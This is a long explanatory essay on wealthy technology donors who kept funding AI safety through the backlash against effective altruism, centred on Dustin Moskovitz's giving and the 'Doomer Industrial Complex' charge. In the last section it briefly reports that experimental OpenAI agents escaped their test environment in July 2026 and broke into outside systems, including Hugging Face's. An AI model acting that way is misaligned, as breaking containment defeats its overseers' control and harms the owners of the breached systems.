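# Technology leaders who kept supporting AI safety through the backlash against effective altruism

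## The backlash, and four ways of supporting AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It was an early source of money and staff for AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. Between late 2022 and the end of 2023, two scandals turned many technology founders and investors against both EA and AI safety. A few very rich people from the same industry kept supporting AI safety, among them Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and, less steadily, Elon Musk. They supported quite different things, and much of the dispute since 2022 comes from treating those things as the same.

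### How effective altruists came to fund AI safety

The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, but the central idea is older. In 1972 the philosopher Peter Singer argued that a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim on a person's help as a neighbour's child. Effective altruists conclude that donors should compare causes and give where another dollar does the most good. They commonly ask how large a problem is, how much of it extra money would solve, and how much others already spend on it. Many choose global health or the treatment of farm animals.

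The same reasoning led effective altruists to AI. If people who are not yet born count as much as the living, then even a small existential risk (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) matters a great deal, and in the early 2010s hardly anyone was funding research on the risk from AI. A few small groups in California and Oxford already worked on it, and their members mixed with the effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely fund, gave at least $30 million to the AI company OpenAI in its early years, according to Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*. Open Philanthropy executive Holden Karnofsky also took a seat on OpenAI's board. In 2021 a group of OpenAI researchers left to found a competitor, Anthropic, and Karnofsky was married to one of the founders. So by 2022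 people close to EA had ties to two of the leading AI companies and to many of the nonprofits worried about them.

### Two Novembers

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the best-known effective altruist in business, and the foundation he had set up a year earlier was a major donor to the movement's organisations. The foundation closed at once. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The lost funding was serious, but the damage to the movement's reputation probably lasted longer, because a movement that prided itself on careful reasoning about doing good had celebrated a man who was stealing from his customers.

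Some of the hostility predates the scandal. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), whose name is a play on effective altruism, first appeared in a newsletter in May 2022, six months before FTX failed. It is the view that technology, including AI, should advance as fast as possible with little restraint. Its supporters mostly consider the risk of extinction from AI negligible, and argue that competing firms would deal with it better than a government could. They call their opponents "doomers" or "decels", short for decelerationists. In 2023, the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan both added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

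Andreessen, who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made the most famous statement of these ideas in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He wrote that slowing AI down would cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He also listed the ideas he regarded as enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". The list covers the work of people with little in common, such as bank compliance officers and philosophers who study human extinction. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, complained that Andreessen had attacked everything between his own extreme and the opposite one.

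A month later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. This event settled how most people saw the story. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave, investors pressed for Altman's return, and he had his job back within five days. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, and both lost their seats.

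Founders and investors linked the crisis at OpenAI to effective altruism while the facts were still coming in. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, called it the movement's second disaster in a year, after FTX, but acknowledged that nobody could yet tell how much EA had to do with it. Vinod Khosla, the first venture investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism in *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. The following month he told Fortune (2023) that the danger of a sentient AI killing people was "not worthy of a conversation" and that China was a far greater worry.

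Later evidence fits the coup story badly. At the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Toner testified that the board had acted on a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight. Toner had an obvious reason to describe it that way. But the co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom nobody has shown to belong to the EA camp, confirmed at the same trial that he had written the board a memo in 2023 accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", as Fortune (2026) reported. A memo written for the board's own use is better evidence of motive than a later defence. Safety was still part of the dispute. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures, though a director could object to that whatever their view of the long-term future.

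### Four things the backlash ran together

Armstrong's phrase combines three labels in one accusation, and such lumping together continued. In 2024 Tan, by then head of the startup incubator Y Combinator, saw a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported SB 1047, a California bill on the largest AI models. Some of them had received money from Tallinn. *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024) reports that Tan commented, "EA just doing EA things." The complaint has some merit, because groups that share a funder should not be counted as fully independent voices. But it treats who funded the groups, who belongs to EA and whether the bill is bad as one question, when each needs its own answer. At least four things should be distinguished: believing that AI carries existential risk, belonging to the EA movement, paying for safety work, and backing binding rules.

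Believing that AI could end humanity is a judgement about probabilities, and it commits a person to very little. Altman warned of existential threats while turning OpenAI into a commercial power, a combination DailyAI remarked on at the time, and no one took him for an effective altruist. The belief also doesn't determine which laws a person supports. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has built a company around the dangers of AI, but in June 2024 he thought the kind of regulation in SB 1047 came too early. He wanted the industry to agree first on a "responsible scaling policy", a company's own commitment to add safeguards as its models grow more capable.

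Effective altruism has no membership list, so it is hard to say who belongs to the movement. During the OpenAI crisis, a company spokesman said that none of the directors were effective altruists, but The Daily Beast pointed out that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism. An article in Gulf Times counted Musk and the investor Peter Thiel among the figures "who believe in effective altruism", though in Musk's case the evidence is a conference talk and some praise for a book. Being an effective altruist also does not imply any particular view on AI. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary to prevent malaria can be an effective altruist and still think that fears of killer machines are silly.

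A donor can fund safety work without belonging to effective altruism or believing that AI could cause human extinction. A software company, for example, might fund research on making AI models harder to misuse because its customers want reliable products. It is harder to decide which payments count as support for safety. OpenAI began as a nonprofit counterweight to the commercial laboratories, so Open Philanthropy's grant looked like safety funding when it was made. Critics later saw the grant as having helped speed up the AI race. In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz answered that OpenAI would have started anyway (he put the chance that it wouldn't have at "effectively 0%") and that Karnofsky had used the board seat to press safety and governance concerns on the company's leaders. He acknowledged that a board member's effect is hard to establish, which is true. Moskovitz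 is defending his own grant, but his claim that OpenAI could easily have raised the money elsewhere is plausible.

Another way to support AI safety is to back binding rules, meaning laws with penalties rather than promises a company can withdraw. People can support such rules without considering existential risk, either because they are concerned about the victims of present-day AI or because they want a commercial advantage. Andrew Ng, who once led the Google Brain research team and has long played down fears of human extinction, opposed SB 1047 but told Goldman he would love to see regulations against non-consensual deepfake pornography. When Altman asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, many listeners suspected him of seeking regulatory capture, that is, rules shaped to benefit the firms they are supposed to restrain.

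The distinctions also matter because some kinds of support require more sacrifice than others. Believing in AI safety requires none, while belonging to the effective altruism movement after FTX did some damage to a founder's reputation. Grants cost money, though a billionaire may hardly notice it. For someone who owns an AI company, supporting binding rules can be a greater sacrifice than any of these, at least if the rules would significantly constrain that company.

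### Where the four stood in late 2023

Dustin Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then the work-software company Asana. He and Tuna intend to give away most of their fortune through their foundation, Good Ventures. It funds most of the grants that Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) recommends. After the FTX foundation closed, he wrote that he and his colleagues were "underfunding x-risk" and expected to spend more on it. He said of his standing in the movement, "People debate if I'm core I guess".

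Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped found Skype, has put millions into nonprofits close to EA and into AI startups. He is the main funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grant rounds. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not.

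Vitalik Buterin created the blockchain Ethereum at 19. In 2021 he gave several million dollars' worth of cryptocurrency to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups. In November 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with a 10,000-word essay, "My techno-optimism", proposing defensive accelerationism (d/acc), a middle position that favours protective technologies. Roberts (2023), in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, says he endorsed much of the manifesto but called for more caution about AI.

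Elon Musk runs Tesla and SpaceX, co-founded OpenAI and was one of its first funders, and started a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. In 2015 he spoke at an EA conference and gave $10 million for AI safety research. In 2022 he called a book by the EA philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy", but he never joined the movement. He signed the same letter as Tallinn in March 2023, and that autumn TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* named him and Altman among those who agreed that "something should be done" about AI.

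| As of late 2023 | Believed AI carries existential risk | Belonged to the EA movement | Paid for safety work | Backed binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | Yes | Disputed, by his own account | Yes, on the largest scale | No prominent stand of his own |
| Tallinn | Yes | A leading backer | Yes, regularly | Yes: a moratorium if laboratories would not pause |
| Buterin | Yes | No declared membership | Yes, in large single gifts | Hesitant: cautious about AI, wary of central control |
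| Musk | Yes | No, though he had praised its ideas | Earlier, in 2015 and as a funder of OpenAI | Yes, in general terms |

Only the column for belief is uniform. In the last column, Tallinn and Buterin differ on the lesson of the OpenAI crisis, though both thought AI dangerous and neither was defending the directors. Tallinn concluded that voluntary arrangements such as OpenAI's board were fragile and that the world "should not rely on such governance working as intended". That is an argument for constraints that a company's employees and investors cannot remove within days. Buterin objected to the board itself. He called the structure "an abject failure" that had placed power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people", and someone who takes that lesson will be nearly as suspicious of a small regulatory agency.

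### How hostile the industry was

Andreessen, Tan, Khosla and Armstrong, the loudest voices in the backlash, came from venture capital and cryptocurrency. Khosla had his own money in OpenAI. By 2023 Andreessen had other grievances, including cryptocurrency regulation and a proposed minimum tax on billionaires. These men were influential but did not speak for the whole industry.

Most of the people who ran the AI laboratories took a different view. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. OpenAI's board chose Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He shared some of the directors' fears, according to DailyAI's *Harry Potter and the Effective Altruists running OpenAI* (2023). Even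 the employees' letter is weak evidence of hostility to safety, because Sutskever signed it and testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

Some people fitted neither camp. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, thought the drafters of SB 1047 had misunderstood how people build models, but he told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable was in line with the company's earlier positions. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw no good use for generative AI because of the commercial incentives of the big technology firms.

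So "consensus" is too strong a word for late 2023. A bloc of investors was openly hostile, while the heads of the laboratories talked about extinction and sped up their own development. Their talk may not have meant much, since signing a one-sentence statement required nothing more of them. *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, one of EA's founders, on the board's power to dismiss Altman, the one real check that OpenAI had accepted: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad".

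The hostility has since spread beyond investors to people with more power. David Sacks, an investor who became Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused safety donors of running a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War posted that the country "will NEVER be an effective altruist country" (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini 2026) reports that critics of the administration see its campaign as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

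Other critics now attack EA for being too close to the technology industry. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues from the left that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement to justify its own wealth and power. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI restrained and considers effective altruists too close to the AI companies to do it. A donor who still supports AI safety in 2026 therefore has to answer this criticism as well as the charge of sabotaging the industry.

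## Funding a cause while leaving its movement: Dustin Moskovitz's giving

Moskovitz pays for more AI safety work than any other individual. In June 2024, he wrote in *An update from Good Ventures*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he no longer wanted to be responsible for part of the community that does this work, "even if it seems to have positive EV" (expected value, meaning that it would do good on average). He wanted to keep funding the cause but leave at least some of the movement behind. How far a donor can do that depends on how much control he has over the money.

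### Who decides where the money goes

Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, but Coefficient Giving finds most of the grants. It began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). For most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", its communications director wrote in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). A programme officer investigates a group and proposes a grant, and colleagues review the proposal. Coefficient Giving then recommends the grant to Good Ventures, which pays for it.

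For years Good Ventures accepted nearly every recommendation, so people in the field got used to saying that Open Philanthropy had "funded" this or that. But the organisation never owned the money. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, made the point in a passage that a commenter quoted in the 2024 thread. Berger also wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were becoming more involved again, and would now have input into some decisions that his staff would recently have made on their own. (In the very early days, getting a grant approved meant sending Tuna an email.)

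Moskovitz also sits on Coefficient Giving's board, where he has one vote and not a controlling one, and in 2025 he described himself as its chair. He argued on the Forum that his "apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources", and said he'd be happy to leave the board. He's probably right about the source of his power, but if one couple supplies most of the money in a field, their refusal to fund something works much like a veto, whatever the board's rules are. Moskovitz conceded that his decisions were having a "chilling effect" on Open Philanthropy's staff, which he said he hadn't intended.

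### How much goes to AI safety

By November 2025 the organisation had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away over $4 billion across all causes, according to Coefficient Giving (2025). Its AI safety grants go back to 2015, but their yearly totals are hard to establish because each fund now lists its own featured grants and there is no longer a central database. For the years before 2025, totals for all causes are therefore safer to use. Good Ventures was giving roughly $600 million a year on the organisation's advice around the end of 2024, and Coefficient Giving's total for 2025 was reportedly around $1 billion.

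One compiler added up the public grants of two Coefficient Giving funds and estimated that they gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025. That total could be too low because it omits unpublished grants, or too high because one of the funds covers global catastrophic risks in general, so some of the money may have gone to other dangers, such as pandemics. The gap between Coefficient Giving and other funders is too large for this to matter much. On the same list, the next-largest funder in 2025 was the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy, with $60 million, and Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $35 million.

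The compiler also expects Coefficient Giving to spend $1 billion on AI safety in 2026. This best guess should be treated with caution, because it would mean AI safety getting as much in 2026 as all of the organisation's causes got in 2025. Still, spending does seem to be growing fast. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) notes that a group called Resolution received a $160 million commitment in July 2026, Coefficient Giving's largest AI research grant up to then, though the money may well be spread over several years. The outlet is hostile to effective altruism and puts "AI safety" in scare quotes, so it had no reason to flatter the donor.

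Some of the money that Coefficient Giving directs now comes from other donors. They gave more than $300 million over two years, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of it went to global health, so the AI safety money probably still comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

### The withdrawal

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes" and would not, by default, take up new ones. These sub-causes made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any focus area. It said that rapid expansion had overextended its leaders and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they found more convincing. It added that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

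The announcement didn't list the sub-causes, so readers of the Forum compiled a list. It included the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", research on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Good Ventures had also told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. And it stopped supporting much of the work of the rationalists, a community that overlaps with effective altruism. The rationalist community grew up around the website LessWrong and prides itself on following arguments to unpopular conclusions.

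The five per cent was minor for Good Ventures but could be most of the income of the people affected, since few other donors wanted to fund shrimp welfare or rationalist websites. One commenter compared the cuts to a mass layoff, where employers owe workers more notice than usual because so many people in the same trade are looking for jobs at once. Others complained that potential donors could hardly step in if nobody told them which areas had lost their funding. Berger apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

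### Moskovitz's reasons

Moskovitz spent hours answering critics in the thread. His main explanation was that he felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He was tired of seeing somebody he loathed given a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". He blamed the rationalists' habit of "decoupling", or judging a claim on its merits regardless of who makes it or what else that person believes. He thought this had gradually become a "purity test" that brought in people with extreme opinions so long as they had been right about one unpopular thing. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong, replied that the rationalists were very selective about whom they respected.

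Moskovitz doubted that distancing himself from the grants would spare him blame for them. When a commenter suggested that Good Ventures endow an independent body, so that he could truthfully say he didn't control its choices, he answered that he had once proposed this himself and that his team had correctly told him it was naive. He gave the example of San Francisco, where many people resented him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Moskovitz hadn't voted for Boudin. Good Ventures had made a grant in 2019, for unrelated work, to a group that later supported Boudin.

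Moskovitz was also short of energy, and got frustrated when people kept translating this into "PR risk". He said that every cause took some of his attention, which was harder to spare for causes he didn't fully believe in. After long thought, he still wasn't convinced that insect welfare deserved money that could go to chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it "take the wheel". By contrast, he was willing to put up with anxiety about retribution for his national political work that year, because he believed in it. He also believed in AI safety. He said that it deserved more of his and Tuna's limited resources in this period, and that he felt "more than fully occupied" with it.

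Both of these problems stemmed from the lack of other large donors. Moskovitz had taken the arrival of the FTX foundation as a sign that more were coming, but that no longer felt true after it collapsed. Critics held him responsible even for things he didn't fund, since nobody else was around to fund them. He also thought the movement was becoming less attractive to other donors, and hoped his withdrawal would push people to look for them. This was risky, because a group that loses its main funder may close before it finds another. Moskovitz admitted that the field had already lost "valuable time and energy" by relying on him, and accepted a good deal of the blame.

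### Habryka's rival account

Habryka thought that much of this was a polite way of describing concern for reputation. "Limited capacity", he suggested, meant that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't value certain grants, often because the grants were embarrassing or weird. He called the new policy a "blacklist" of methods, associations and conclusions. His main evidence was Lightcone, which clearly worked on AI safety, a priority for Moskovitz, yet Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer get it a grant. Habryka asked Moskovitz only to judge the rationalists by their effect on AI risk, or to let Open Philanthropy do so, not to approve of them.

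Habryka developed the argument in a podcast the following year. According to the summary in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (Telleen-Lawton, 2025), Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. On this account, Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions, so a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, not just low. If that's right, the policy probably excluded more than Moskovitz himself would have, because the staff had to guess what he might object to and would tend to guess cautiously.

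Open Philanthropy declined to send anyone to record an episode and sent a written response instead. Berger had already answered parts of the argument in the 2024 thread. He said that his staff had never been free to make grants without review, and that they would now face "somewhat more constraints". Habryka predicted that most of them would call the change huge and say they could no longer fund a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but called "huge" a judgement call. He also said that Open Philanthropy was still willing to work on the abandoned areas if another funder wanted to pay. But an anonymous commenter who claimed to have sources inside had heard that managers had told staff "we are not doing XYZ anymore".

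Habryka is not a neutral witness, because his own organisation lost funding. He had also told Moskovitz directly that the combined portfolio of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures was "quite bad for the world", a view he expected the vast majority of readers to reject. Moskovitz at first said that Habryka's guess about reputation and weirdness was "basically right", though he thought the costs fell on the whole movement and not just on himself and Tuna. Research on digital minds, for instance, might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He later withdrew the "basically right" remark, saying that readers had misunderstood what he was agreeing to, but he did accept that the policy was applied in "broad strokes". He said he had tried to cut grants selectively but couldn't tell in advance which ones he would regret,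 and he no longer trusted Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff.

Concern for reputation can't fully explain Moskovitz's choices. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about EA concerned FTX and the fear that AI might destroy humanity, and hardly any of it concerned shrimp. A donor who mainly wanted to avoid criticism would have dropped AI safety first, but Moskovitz decided to concentrate on it. His own account explains this better. He was willing to take criticism for things he strongly believed in, but not for things he was unsure about. Reputation still mattered, because grants that carried more reputational risk required more conviction. Habryka said that he too had meant reputation in a broad sense that covered much of what Moskovitz was describing, so they disagreed less about motives than their argument suggested.

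Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed more deeply about whether the cause can do without the community. Habryka argued that the odd, speculative work had drawn people like Tallinn and Buterin to AI safety in the first place, and that a movement that stopped doing it would lose its best people and its future donors. Moskovitz found this counterintuitive and thought a different approach might have created a much larger coalition. The history gives Habryka some support, at least on existing donors. Buterin's 2021 gift went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a thoroughly rationalist organisation. But that shows what attracted people when hardly anyone else took the subject seriously, and a donor who comes to AI safety in 2026 has many more ways to get involved.

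### More time, more donors and a new name

Moskovitz had complained that he lacked energy and that there were too few other donors, and both problems eased somewhat in 2025. That year he stepped down as chief executive of Asana after 13 years and stayed on as chairman. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded that October, he said that he was an introvert who had never meant to manage people and found the role exhausting. But he thought the main reason for leaving was AI itself. He expects very powerful systems soon, and had been disagreeing with Open Philanthropy's programme officers without having time to argue his side. He was now building prototypes with an AI coding tool to understand the technology first-hand. He therefore became more involved in the cause after stepping back from the community, which suggests that he was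 not looking for a way to leave both quietly.

In the same interview he played down the movement's unity. He complained that people treat effective altruists as a monolith when they disagree with each other about nearly everything and "there is no EA org" to give money to. He placed those who want to pause AI development in "a particular subgroup" and pointed out that he hadn't signed their letter. This is partly a convenient argument for a donor who wants to avoid blame for what his grantees' friends say. He had also deleted his Forum account by May 2025, so his comments in the 2024 thread now appear without his name. But the argument fits what he'd written the year before, when he called the supposed EA view a "complex jumble of opinions".

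On 1 October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider funding work on digital minds, a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and a few smaller areas such as speculative research on the long-term future. He didn't think this was a huge change, because Open Philanthropy was by then working with more donors and could often find another funder for a good project.

On 18 November 2025 Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, for what it said were practical reasons. Outsiders confused it with better-known organisations, and many thought it was the same as Good Ventures. "Open" had originally referred partly to an unusual degree of transparency, including published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, which the staff had given up as the organisation grew. The new name was meant to suggest that the organisation could multiply the effect of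 any donor's money, as a coefficient multiplies the term next to it. It turned its programmes into funds that outsiders could join, and invited anyone looking to give over $250,000 a year to get in touch.

Neither of the two announcements mentions effective altruism. Moskovitz had said in 2024 that he wanted an organisation that was "not synonymous" with his foundation, and the renaming served that aim. Escaping a damaged brand may also have been a reason, although the name "Open Philanthropy" never referred to effective altruism. Donors other than Good Ventures gave over $100 million through the organisation in 2024, and more than twice as much in 2025 by mid-November. Since most of that money went to global health, the new structure has so far done little to make AI safety less dependent on one couple.

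In 2026 Coefficient Giving went further and began recruiting founders. Its *Project Tailwind* calls for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives, on the grounds that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns". This suggests that money is no longer the main constraint, at least for the kinds of work Coefficient Giving likes.

### Back among the rationalists

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) runs grant rounds in which advisers estimate how much each extra dollar to an applicant would be worth, and software calculates the grants. When SFF invited applications for 2026, it named only Tallinn as the round's funder. It expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in the main round, but the total came to $63.64 million, according to its home page. Much of the extra money came from Moskovitz, who is listed alongside Tallinn as a source in 70 grant entries,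 with his amounts adding up to about $29 million.

Moskovitz's largest grant, of $3,011,000, went to Lightcone Infrastructure, which Habryka had accused him of blacklisting two years earlier. Tallinn gave it well under $1 million in the same round. As recently as December 2025, Lightcone had asked individuals for help in its fundraising appeal, *Toss a bitcoin to your Lightcone*, because institutional funders had cut back, supposedly for political reasons. Moskovitz also gave $480,000 to PauseAI Global, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems, though a year earlier he had been keeping his distance from people who wanted such a halt. His other grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund include $785,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, and over $1 million for research on extending human lifespans.

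SFF lists these payments on its home page and in its grant list but doesn't explain them there. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI and one of the round's advisers, says that more funds were available than in earlier years, but not why Moskovitz joined. Moskovitz has made no known public statement about either the Lightcone or the PauseAI grant, so any account of his motives is guesswork.

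He may simply have deferred to the advisers. They had over 200 applications to assess and were supposed to spend about 30 hours on the job, and a donor who relies on their judgement may not have a view of his own on every recipient. This could explain the PauseAI grant, which is less than 2% of what he gave in the round. But deferring would also be a change of principle, because in 2024 Moskovitz insisted that he was responsible for grants "downstream" of his decisions no matter who had chosen them. By that standard he is responsible for the PauseAI grant, even if he never read the application.

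The Lightcone grant is much less likely to be an oversight, since it is Moskovitz's largest and he is also backing Habryka's next project. In the summer of 2026 Habryka launched a platform where donors can fund projects together, which he described in his post *Lightcone Commons*. Donors rank the projects they want to support, or the evaluators whose judgement they trust. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. His tentative list of funders included $10 million from Tallinn, on condition that others matched it, and about $5 million from Moskovitz, rising to $10 million over the first year if the round went well.

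The platform happens to fit most of what Moskovitz had asked for in 2024. It brings in other donors, lets each of them see exactly where their money would go before they commit, and takes as little as ten hours of a donor's time, or two or three for one who brings a trusted evaluator. But it doesn't protect donors from association, because none of them can block another's grants. Despite their quarrel, Moskovitz had also told Habryka that he felt "quite aligned" with him on the need for more donors, after Habryka complained in the thread that Open Philanthropy had discouraged him from building tools to attract them. The grants are compatible with two explanations. With more free time and more donors to share the blame, Moskovitz may have decided that he could fund the rationalists again without being responsible for them, or he may have changed his mind about how useful they are.

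## Whether donors manufactured public fear of AI: the charge and Moskovitz's answers

In November 2025 David Sacks, then Donald Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that Americans' distrust of AI was not organic, and that donors such as Moskovitz had paid for it. He called these donors and the groups they fund the "Doomer Industrial Complex". His charge combines four claims: that a few donors pay for most AI safety groups, that the groups act in concert, that their campaigns cause the distrust rather than people's own experience of AI, and that the resulting rules serve the donors. Each could be true without the others, and some have much better evidence than others.

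### From congressional fellows to a "$43 billion machine"

An earlier version of the charge concerned congressional staff more than public opinion. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, a 2023 Politico investigation, described how Open Philanthropy was paying for AI policy staff in Congress through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had in effect created the year before. US law lets such nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows who work in government, and Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. The three senators leading Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow, though one fellow worked mainly on biosecurity. Open Philanthropy had also given large sums to think tanks that advised Congress, including more than $15 million to RAND that spring.

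The critics who spoke to Politico feared almost the opposite of what Sacks fears. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and so spare the technology companies. Tim Stretton, who works on congressional oversight at a watchdog group, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic and its money was paying people who might draft the laws. Open Philanthropy replied that it had played no active role in choosing or placing the fellows, and Horizon's director said his organisation didn't screen applicants for their beliefs. But Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", while also promising ideological diversity. Politico's report has the most solid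 evidence of any on the donors, but that evidence concerns influence on officials, not on the public.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, mapped the whole field, listing hundreds of groups and tracing much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried, according to Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*. She works from public funding data and old posts on the movement's forums. Her best-known claim is that effective altruists have put over $1 billion into existential risk from AI. She explained on X that two earlier summaries, of $500 million and $883 million, had left out $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Adding it gave her about $1.1 billion or $1.5 billion. The institute therefore accounts for roughly half of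 the total, and it has not necessarily spent that money on persuading anyone.

Sacks used Weiss-Blatt's research to explain public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI did more good than harm, and he blamed the difference on "propaganda money". Sacks, who wants light regulation, was still making this argument in January 2026, when he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, as Fortune (2026) reported. He has since left the White House and started an AI super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections.

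*The $43 Billion Machine*, published in 2026 by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, gives a much larger figure. It summarises a report on EA donors and Anthropic's founders, board members, investors and employees, who by the group's count have spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The group wants federal law to override state AI laws, and it openly worries about Republicans' election prospects.

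*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) makes the most specific accusation. Writing in October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, Wang alleges that a network of effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang claims the network exploited three events that year. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face. A week later, employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic. Wang's evidence for the network comes from staff biographies, accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, political donation records and lists of funders.

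### How concentrated the money is

Sacks and Weiss-Blatt are mostly right that a few people pay for the field. Coefficient Giving gives several times as much to AI safety as any other funder, and Moskovitz himself has complained about this. Politico found that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank whose experts have testified in Congress on extreme risks from AI, got almost all its money from Open Philanthropy. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff, compares the field to other elite-led projects, such as the nuclear safety community, and contrasts it with mass movements such as the climate movement. Because so few people fund the field, a long list of organisations is poor evidence of wide support, though plenty of good causes also began among a few well-connected people.

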